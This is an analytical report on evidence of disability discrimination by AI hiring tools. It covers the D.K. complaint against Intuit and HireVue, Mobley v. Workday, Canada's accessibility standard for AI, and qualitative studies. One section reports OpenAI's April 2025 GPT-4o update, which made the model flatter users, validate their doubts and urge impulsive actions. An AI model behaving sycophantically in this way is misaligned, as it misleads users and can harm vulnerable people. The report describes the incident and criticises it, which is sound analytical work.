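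### D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue

A 2025 complaint shows how much of this evidence one person can gather. D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman, worked for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. When she applied for a promotion, Intuit assessed her with a video interview on HireVue's platform. On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Colorado branch, a law firm and the legal advocacy group Public Justice (2025) filed a complaint for her with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division.

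According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*, D.K. worked for Intuit for five tax seasons and earned a bonus in each. In the last three she was a tax expert lead, handling questions that a team of about 400 associates could not resolve. She also served on the company's Accessibility Team, and in 2023 she told its chair that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. Her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion to seasonal manager, and she did in spring 2024.

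Intuit invited her to the video interview on June 21. D.K. alleges that the email gave a contact for technical support but no information about accommodations. She expected some of the spoken instructions and questions to lack subtitles, so she asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software. She says that this option was missing when she began the interview, so she had to rely on the automatic captions in Google's Chrome browser, which made more mistakes, particularly when the interviewer used complicated words.

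Intuit rejected D.K. on August 13. Six weeks later she received an email advising her to give more concise and direct answers, adapt her communication style to different audiences and "practice active listening". The return address and generic wording led her to believe that HireVue's automated analysis had produced the advice. In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she called the feedback deeply offensive and criticized both the software and the people who interpreted the results.

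Both companies told HR Dive the complaint was entirely without merit. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said the complaint relied on a mistaken assumption about the technology, because Intuit had not used an AI-based HireVue assessment.

Friedman's reply, if correct, defeats only part of the complaint. D.K.'s lawyers argue that speech-recognition software probably mistranscribed her speech because of her deaf accent, and that a scoring model then gave the faulty transcript a lower score. They cite a study in which several speech-recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. The study makes their theory plausible but isn't evidence about D.K.'s own interview. The theory also fails if no such software scored her. The complaint about missing captions doesn't depend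 on how she was scored, because someone who can't be sure what the question was may give a worse answer whether a person or a model assesses it.

The allegation about captions is also the easiest to check. Anyone with access to the version of the interview that D.K. took could see whether it offered captions, and her emails with Intuit would show what she requested and how the company replied.

Showing that she would otherwise have won the promotion is much harder than showing that the assessment was flawed. Her record suggests she was a strong candidate, and according to the complaint, Intuit promotes many people from her role each year. But the complaint does not give the number of candidates or openings, or compare her with the people Intuit chose. Her lawyers state only on "information and belief" that those people were not deaf or Indigenous.

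The strength of the feedback email as evidence depends on how often Intuit gave other rejected candidates the same advice about active listening. If 60% of candidates whose deafness had lowered their rating would receive this advice, compared with 30% of other rejected candidates, receiving it would double the odds that deafness had lowered D.K.'s rating. If 60% of both groups would receive it, the odds would not change. Intuit could check how common the advice was by comparing D.K.'s email with those it sent to other rejected candidates.

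A clearer example of faulty measurement in the complaint involves a different tool. In D.K.'s first year, Intuit used software to measure how closely she followed a script on customer calls. She alleges that it mistranscribed her speech because of her accent and marked her as departing from the script when she had not. Her supervisors told her that nothing could be done, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. This allegation covers all three parts of the explanation: the software measured the match between a transcript and a script, her accent led to errors in the transcript, and an accurate transcript would have raised her score. A recording of one call could confirm it. Moving her to chat removed her calls from the data, so her later scores would not have revealed the fault.

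No agency or court is known to have ruled on these allegations. The agencies investigate first and may try to arrange a settlement, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. D.K. could sue within 90 days of receiving a right-to-sue letter. Federal law requires the EEOC to keep such complaints confidential, so outsiders can infer little from the lack of news.

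### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known US lawsuit over hiring software also began with one person, but its main claim now depends on group outcomes. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use software from Workday, a human resources technology company, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

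Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. She found that his own experience was not enough to show that a specific practice caused a broad disparity, as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) explains. A simple calculation supports her caution. If each application had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be 0.6%, but with a 1% chance it would be 37%. Even a very unlikely run of rejections would not show its cause, which could be his age, race or disability, or a weakness in his résumé that every employer noticed.

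In July 2024, Lin allowed part of the amended case to proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). In May 2025, she let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. For that claim, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparate impact on older applicants, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. Lin reasoned that the applicants were all challenging one alleged policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. Evidence about that system could therefore decide the question for everyone, even though their qualifications and rejection rates differed (the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). In July 2026, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact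 claims under the age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

The disability claim that survived a challenge in June 2026 is narrower. Jill Hughes, one of the later plaintiffs, has asthma and is a cancer survivor. Lin dismissed her disability claim in March but gave her leave to amend it. HR Dive (2026) reports that she now alleges that Workday's tools used data such as interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment. If so, a tool could penalize the effects of an illness without any record of the illness.

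Lin let this claim continue on procedural grounds. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday argued Hughes had added a theory the court had not authorized, and Lin found that the theory fell within the permission she had given. Workday did not use that motion to dispute whether the allegations were sufficient, according to a discussion by lawyers at the same firm, Duane Morris. Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools use employment gaps, or whether doing so would be unlawful.

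The theory is sound enough. The EEOC's 2022 document gave the example of a chatbot that rejects everyone with a significant employment gap, including a person who had stopped working for medical treatment. To prove that this happened to her, Hughes would need evidence that a Workday feature assessed her, that it responded to a gap or something similar, that her illness caused the gap, and that she would otherwise have done better. One of the challenged features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. Testers could submit her résumé with and without the gap to see whether the gap changes the feature's result.

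A group average might not reveal this harm. If a tenth of disabled applicants had a gap caused by treatment and the tool halved their chances, the impact ratio for all disabled applicants would be 0.95. The plaintiffs are still seeking nationwide classes for disability, as well as for race, sex and age. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject those classes and break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

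Workday disputes the idea of a single policy, arguing that two different companies built the three features at issue and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over do not include it. This is a serious problem for a statistical claim, because people who joined the case can state their ages, but a comparison also needs the ages of applicants who did not join.

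Another, weaker argument from Workday is that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But these plaintiffs came forward because employers kept rejecting them, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers whether or not the features did any harm. A fair test would compare the success rates of all older and younger applicants at both groups.

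Workday also contends that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, just as HireVue denies that its AI assessed D.K. Applicants can seldom rebut such claims, because a rejection email does not list the features an employer had switched on. Candidates learn from New York's required notice that an employer uses an automated tool, but they do not get a record of their own assessment from it. A short log for each applicant, listing the tool, its version, the result and what a recruiter did with it, would help honest employers as much as wronged applicants.

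### Canada's accessibility standard for AI

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025), published in December 2025, does not rely on lawsuits for evidence from single cases. The committee that wrote it, led by Treviranus, started from her view that many disabled people will remain outliers even in fully representative data. The standard therefore combines group measurements, including separate performance results for disabled people, with protections that an individual can use without statistics.

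Under the standard, each organisation keeps a public registry for its AI systems that lists harms, contested decisions, reported barriers and reports of inequitable treatment of disabled people. The registry covers low- and medium-impact decisions as well as high-impact ones, because many small harms to the same person can add up. People can submit feedback or contest a decision anonymously. The organisation must acknowledge the report, give a timetable, explain what it will do and allow an appeal. It then enters reports of harm in the registry if the person consents and it can protect their privacy.

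Under a second provision, an organisation may not use a lack of quantifiable certainty as a reason to postpone effective protection where there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm. The employer in an earlier example, which receives twelve applications a year from screen-reader users, would need nine years of records to detect a halved selection rate. If each assessment takes a recruiter two hours, assessing all twelve applicants in person would take 24 hours a year.

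The rule is less clear about expensive measures. One unexplained rejection is a poor reason to withdraw a tool that works for thousands of people, and the standard does not specify how strong the evidence of a threat must be. The three-part explanation could help. An employer could offer another assessment as soon as someone reports a plausible problem, and stop using the tool if the employer can reproduce the fault but cannot fix it. The standard does require an organisation to halt a system that no longer meets accessibility or equity criteria for disabled people because it has deteriorated.

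The third protection is a right to an equivalent alternative, one that is as available, timely, affordable and convenient for the disabled person as the AI process. They can ask for a human with relevant expertise to make the decision, or to supervise or have the final say over one made with AI. In one of the standard's examples, a blind student takes an exam monitored by a camera that may track eye movements. The student must be able to choose a human supervisor without penalty.

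This would have mattered to D.K., whose complaint says she was afraid to ask Intuit to waive the HireVue interview because it had never offered to do so and she thought asking would hurt her chances. Applicants can more easily use a right that the employer announces to everyone than ask for a favour. The expertise requirement is important because human assessors can discriminate too, as the experiments with real employers showed. Employers should also record who chooses the alternative and how they fare, so that the audit includes them.

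Although the standard uses the word "shall" for its requirements, they bind only organisations that adopt it, unless a law or regulation makes it mandatory. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend its standards to the responsible minister but has no power to enforce this one. The standard's case for registries rests on reasoning, since it gives no results from an organisation that has kept such a registry.

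### Complaints as data

The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Ten confirmed complaints show that a tool harmed at least ten people. If half of the people harmed complain, the tool harmed about 20, and if only 1% complain, it harmed about 1,000. An employer rarely knows which rate is closer to the truth. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the tool harmed nobody. If it harms 20 people and each has a 5% chance of complaining, there is a 36% chance that none of them will.

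Complaints and lawsuits also overrepresent people with good records and good advice. D.K. had five seasons of performance records, knew how to request an accommodation at Intuit and found lawyers to represent her. An outside applicant may have only a one-line rejection, and someone who abandoned an inaccessible form before the tool scored them may not know that AI was involved. These cases are therefore unsuitable for estimating which disabilities a tool harms most often, but this does not weaken the evidence in any one case.

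Time and money narrow the selection further. According to the EEOC's document, a person has 180 days to file a federal complaint, or 300 if a state or local employment discrimination law also covers the employer. D.K.'s lawyers filed 218 days after her rejection, which would have been too late under the shorter limit. She had waited 43 days for the feedback and then asked for her personnel file, but Intuit had provided only minimal documents by the time of the complaint. Even in well-known cases, lawyers can struggle for resources. In January 2026, Mobley's lawyers were disputing the judge's accusations of unreasonable delay and looking for other firms to join them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

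A public registry makes reporting easier and can reveal patterns that no single complainant could see. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Suppose 30 customers of a vendor that size each receive one complaint that a calendar control does not work with a screen reader. Each employer would see one applicant with a technical problem, but a shared registry would contain 30 reports of the same fault.

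Complaints can also be compared with one another when nobody knows how many people used each tool. Drug regulators search reports of side effects in this way. Take an illustrative registry of 400 reports about video-interview tools:

| | Reports about tool A | Reports about all other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Missing captions | 12 | 18 |
| Other problems | 28 | 342 |
| Total | 40 | 360 |
| Share about captions | 30% | 5% |

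The share of reports that concern captions is six times as high for tool A as for other tools. If caption problems were spread evenly across all 400 reports, only about three of the 40 about tool A would concern them. The comparison does not require knowing how many applicants are deaf or what share of them complain, but it does assume that people are about as likely to report caption problems with one tool as with another.

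That assumption can fail. News coverage of a lawsuit over captions may prompt more people to report the same problem with the same tool. Many unrelated complaints can also hide the pattern. If 200 more people reported that tool A loaded slowly, the share of its reports about captions would fall to 5% (12 of 240), even if nothing had improved for deaf applicants. A high share is therefore a reason to inspect the tool to find out whether the fault is real.

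This kind of search requires reports in a common format that includes the tool and its version, the step that failed, any assistive technology used and the result of a second attempt. The Canadian standard lists what a registry must cover but does not prescribe such a format. Under the standard, each organisation starts with its own registry and would have to submit its reports to a shared public system once one is established.

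Privacy limits how much detail a registry can publish. An entry about a Deaf Pawnee woman who sought promotion at a tax software company would identify D.K. to her colleagues even without her name or initials. The standard's privacy conditions could therefore exclude some of the most unusual cases, which group statistics are least likely to capture. Recording the fault separately from the person would avoid much of this problem. A vendor fixing missing subtitles needs to know which interview version and questions were affected, but not the applicant's ethnicity, employer or job.

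## Qualitative evidence: interviews, expert testers and audits by affected people

People can only complain about a harm if they know that something went wrong, and they must then decide to report it. Researchers can look for harms without waiting for complaints. They can ask disabled people about hiring software, watch them use it, or help them audit it themselves. These methods produce mostly descriptions and few counts, but they can uncover kinds of harm that nobody had thought to measure.

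| Form | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and focus groups | People's accounts of their experiences, or their reactions to a tool | Kinds of harm and how people respond to them |
| Observed use | A task, the participant's usual assistive technology and a researcher watching | The step that failed and the reason |
| Open-ended expert testing | Hours of free use by people who know how the system should behave | Examples of odd behaviour and suspicions to check |
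| User-led audits | A community's own questions, often with some guidance | Cases the community considers harmful, with its reasons |

### What applicants learn from an interviewer

Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, studied software that scores recorded video interviews. They held five focus groups with 11 disabled people and interviewed eight more. Twelve of the 19 had a mobility disability, four were blind or had low vision, four were neurodivergent, and ten had more than one disability. The researchers asked about past interviews, then showed participants a marketing video from HireVue and explained how such software turns measurements of faces and voices into a score. They paused for reactions at each stage.

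An audit could in principle test many of the participants' concerns, such as whether the software marks people down for avoiding eye contact. But participants also said that they use interviews to assess the employer. A woman who walks with a limp noticed whether interviewers offered her a choice of stairs or lift. Another participant watched how they reacted to her guide dog. A few deliberately disclosed a disability to see how interviewers responded. A recorded interview with no interviewer deprives applicants of this information. Selection rates cannot measure this loss, because it affects even applicants whom the software scores fairly and the employer hires.

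One participant had relied on asking interviewers to clarify their questions. This works as an accommodation, although an employer would probably never record it as one, and it is unavailable when there is no interviewer to ask.

The study is better evidence about what these applicants need than about how the software behaves, because ten of the 19 had never taken an AI interview and were reacting to the researchers' description. The criticism about losing a two-way conversation applies however a vendor calculates its scores, but the criticism about eye contact doesn't apply to a vendor that scores only the words of an answer.

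### Watching people take hiring tests

Interviews depend on what people noticed and remember, whereas observed-use studies let researchers see difficulties as they happen. In *Not Seeing the Whole Picture* (2026), nine visually impaired people each spent about 150 minutes using an AI assistant for designing their own assistive devices. They thought aloud as they worked and could not ask the researchers about the tool, so the sessions showed where the assistant left them stuck.

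*Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), a study by the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, observed 17 disabled people taking hiring tests. Eleven did or wanted hourly work, and six were lawyers or law students. Seven had cognitive disabilities, seven had vision disabilities and six had difficulty walking, with some overlap. Each participant attempted up to eight simulated assessments on two test-preparation websites, then gave an hour-long interview.

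Nine people could not complete at least one assessment because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. The worst results came from an arithmetic game in which players clicked on equations in different parts of the screen. Seven people could not complete it, and nine of the other ten scored below the fifth percentile.

Chance cannot explain that result, even though the sample is small. If the ten had been typical of the people whose scores set the percentiles, the probability of nine or more scoring so low would be less than one in a billion. But those people were presumably other users of the websites, some of whom had practised, so lack of practice may explain part of the gap.

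Watching and interviewing these applicants pointed to causes other than poor arithmetic for their low scores. Most of the blind and low-vision participants reported that their screen readers could not interpret the assessments. A participant with a brain injury thought the tests really measured the speed of visual processing. Another participant, who argues motions in court, had scored in the fourth percentile on one of the games. The 15 participants who finished a test of emotional intelligence, which asked them to name the emotion in a photograph of a face, averaged 31 out of 100. Autistic participants objected that the photographs lacked the social context they use in real life to work out how someone feels.

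The study's weak point is that it had no non-disabled comparison group. In the video interview, software classified the expressions of only one of 14 people as "happy", in two of that person's nine answers. It classified the person's other seven answers as "disgust". Without results from non-disabled people, nobody can tell whether the software performs this badly on everyone. Luria and colleagues also could not confirm that the practice tests matched the versions employers buy. Luria, Scherer and colleagues republished the study in 2026 as the conference paper *Disqualified by Disability*.

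### Workarounds that look like success

Counts of how many people finish each step of an application miss barriers that applicants get past with extra effort or expense. *Working with the Machine*, a survey report from the American Foundation for the Blind (Shock and Silverman, 2026), quotes a blind candidate who had to take a test of spoken English. The software warned sternly against having other applications open, so the candidate closed the screen reader, paid a friend to click the buttons, and reached the next stage. The employer's records would show only that the candidate completed the test and advanced.

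Another candidate had to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face but could not hold a phone or turn their head to the right, so a caregiver helped. A participant in *Screened Out* got through a balloon-inflating game by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, which few screen-reader users know how to do.

The survey also gives rough frequencies. Of 362 people who had looked for work in the previous two years, 197 answered questions about automated tests and interviews. Among them, 15% of disabled candidates (21 people) and 5% of non-disabled candidates (three people) reported trouble other than running out of time. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but it makes it less likely that the stories describe ordinary annoyances with software. However, 72% of the people in the analysis had a degree, and less educated applicants may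 have different problems.

Some people avoid the test altogether. One of Luria and colleagues' participants would look for another job if an employer required such tests.

### Deciding what a speech metric should count

Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

Suppose an applicant says "I have never missed a deadline" and the software leaves out one word. The error rate is one in six whether the missing word is "have" or "never", but losing "have" preserves the meaning, while losing "never" makes the applicant appear to admit missing a deadline.

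The metric also requires a correct transcript for comparison, and it isn't obvious what counts as correct for someone who stutters. A person who repeats a word three times may want the transcript to include it once, while a speech therapist may need all three. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on stuttered speech and surveyed 70 people, including adults who stutter and speech-language pathologists. They concluded that researchers do not systematically base their evaluation methods or priorities on users' needs.

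*A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of technology for people who communicate through a speech device. Much of the research aims to make the devices faster, but studies have found that users also care about reacting in time to make a joke and having a voice that feels like their own. Some want an audibly disabled voice, while others prefer a synthetic voice that listeners understand more easily than their natural speech. A new voice that should suit someone better can still feel wrong because they have used the old one for years.

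These preferences are hard to measure, but in a position paper, Teleki and colleagues propose a way to evaluate expressive speech. The user reports what they meant to convey, the listener reports what they understood, and the researcher examines the gap using criteria the user has set. The paper does not test this method.

### Audits by the people affected

In a user-led audit, the people affected decide what counts as a failure. One reason not to leave this to professional auditors, according to *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of search rankings, is that they have discretion wherever the rules are ambiguous and may have a market incentive not to challenge the status quo. The New York auditor described earlier, with no published failures, fits that concern.

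Auditors don't need technical training to contribute. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), queer community members without auditing expertise used guided questions and a list of harm types to identify concrete harms from their own experience. They worked with hypothetical scenarios, so auditors would still have to test a deployed product for these harms.

Explanations make such findings more useful. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), disabled people in the United States and India rated comments from 0 to 10 for toxicity and ableism and gave their reasons. Language models did the same for those comments. If a person rates a comment 8 and a model rates it 2, the ratings show that they disagree, but a developer needs the person's reason to know what the model missed.

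According to *WeAudit* (2025), practitioners at companies struggle to guide ordinary users towards productive tests and to turn the results into something they can act on. The project built a workflow and tool for both users and practitioners. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collects conversation logs together with what each user was trying to do and whether they thought it worked. The user's purpose matters because an answer that satisfies one person may be useless to another who asked the same question. None of these projects had disabled applicants audit a hiring tool that employers use, which would be the most relevant test here.

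### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

Expert testers can also notice a problem before anyone has a name or a metric for it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

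OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release specifically measured sycophancy.

Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off and were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update, and it chose to release it. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about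 a day.

The A/B test was bad at detecting this fault because it measured users' approval, and people often like flattery. A larger test would have measured their approval more precisely and made the release look safer. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

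Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. OpenAI also called its decision wrong. But this is a single case, and we know about it because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI did not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble, so we can't tell from its account how reliable their unease is. An impression doesn't have to be very reliable to justify a short delay, though. OpenAI could have asked the testers which responses bothered them, written a few dozen prompts in which the user is clearly wrong or about to do something rash, and counted how often the old and new models gave similar responses.

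Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let some users opt in to an early "alpha" phase. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It published these commitments within a week of the rollback, too soon to show whether it would keep them. If the alpha phase attracts mainly enthusiasts, it could miss the people whom flattery could hurt most, such as someone in a mental health crisis, because they may not volunteer.

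### How researchers check their interpretations

Researchers usually analyse interviews by coding them, which means giving the same label to passages that make a similar point and grouping the labels into themes. In *Surveilling Suitability*, the researcher who had attended every session drafted 16 codes, refined them with two colleagues and grouped them under four themes. Colleagues can challenge a label that fits a passage badly, but they may share the researcher's assumptions.

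Some teams also have people label the same material separately and measure how far they agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *DisaBench*, the disability test described earlier, Kim and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.31 for judgements of whether a response was harmful. The evaluators agreed on 73% of responses, but they would have agreed on about 61% by chance, since they considered most responses harmless. For responses involving pity, kappa was only 0.09.

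Kim and colleagues argue that the low agreement mostly reflects real disagreement among disabled people rather than vague instructions, because the same instructions produced much better agreement on physical harm. That is plausible, and if they are right, a single harm rate is misleading. The published rate of 23.6% depends on how a fifth person settled 143 disputes. It would be about 13% if all the disputed responses were counted as safe, and 40% if all were counted as harmful.

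Other researchers choose not to use agreement scores. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people for about an hour each. One researcher coded all the transcripts and the others reviewed the codes. They put depth of interpretation ahead of agreement between coders, so readers have to judge the interpretation from the quotations. One participant pasted job advertisements into a word-cloud generator to find keywords for her cover letters. The researchers call this "strategic counter-navigation" of employers' filters, but it could also be ordinary job-hunting. Shock and Silverman found that 62% of candidates used AI in their job search, whether or not they were disabled, and that both groups used it in similar ways.

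Qualitative researchers often choose participants for variety rather than to mirror the population. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of 12 disabled users of AI assistants, invited volunteers in waves and gave priority to groups with few volunteers, including people who were deaf or hard of hearing, had several disabilities, or had cut back their use of AI. A random sample of 12 could easily have included none of them. The proportions in a sample chosen for variety can't be used to estimate proportions in the population.

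Many studies stop recruiting at saturation, the point where new interviews add nothing new. Saturation is limited evidence that a study has found every theme. If the last five interviews produced no new theme, then by the exact version of the rule of three, up to 45% of further interviews could still produce one, even if the researchers picked participants at random. Kameswaran and colleagues stopped at 19 because answers had begun to repeat, but their table of participants lists nobody with a hearing disability. Their interviews could have reached saturation without anyone mentioning the missing captions at the centre of D.K.'s complaint.

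The most convincing check is to turn a finding into a test that others can repeat. Besides giving disabled contributors a veto, Kim and colleagues kept a category of harm only if they could observe it in models' responses. One category covers answers that feed a harmful pattern of thought. In one prompt, a user who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A complete list does what the user asked, so a test of helpfulness could count it as a success, but it may deepen the user's fear. Half of the responses to everyday prompts about this kind of mental-health harm were harmful. The two automated detectors mentioned earlier caught harmful responses only in the stereotyping category.

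### Which objections stand

Critics can fairly object that the samples are small and made up of volunteers. As with red teaming, this weakens a study that finds no problem much more than one that finds a problem. If a fault affects 10% of disabled applicants, a random sample of 17 has an 83% chance of including someone affected. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 16%, and it may be lower still for a sample of volunteers.

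Qualitative findings depend on who interprets them, though recordings, separate coding and repeatable tests limit how far a researcher can read a favoured theory into the data. These safeguards don't make up for what participants don't know. Some of Luria and colleagues' participants believed that employers deliberately use hiring tests to exclude disabled people, and many of Imteyaz and colleagues' believed that software had filtered out their applications for lacking a keyword. They may be right, but confirming it would take the employer's documents or a matched-pair test.

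Another objection is that companies consult disabled people for show. Paying participants helps, and it also improves the evidence, because people with spare time and money are more able to attend unpaid sessions. Kameswaran and colleagues paid $50 for a session of up to 90 minutes, and Imteyaz and colleagues paid $30 an hour. It is harder to give participants influence. The contributors' veto in *DisaBench* gave them power over what the test measures, but not over whether a company releases a model that does badly on it. Kim and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, acknowledge that a company has a motive to define harms in ways that make them easy to fix. Consultation remains open to the objection that it is for show wherever an organisation can ignore the findings without giving a reason.

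Interviews also don't show how common a problem is. Nine of Luria and colleagues' 17 participants (53%) could not finish at least one assessment, but that percentage can't be generalized to all disabled applicants because the researchers chose participants for their variety. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from 28% to 77%. Estimating how common a problem is requires a larger survey or usage records, and interviews can supply the questions. For example, an employer could ask every applicant whether they had to turn off any assistive technology to take the test.
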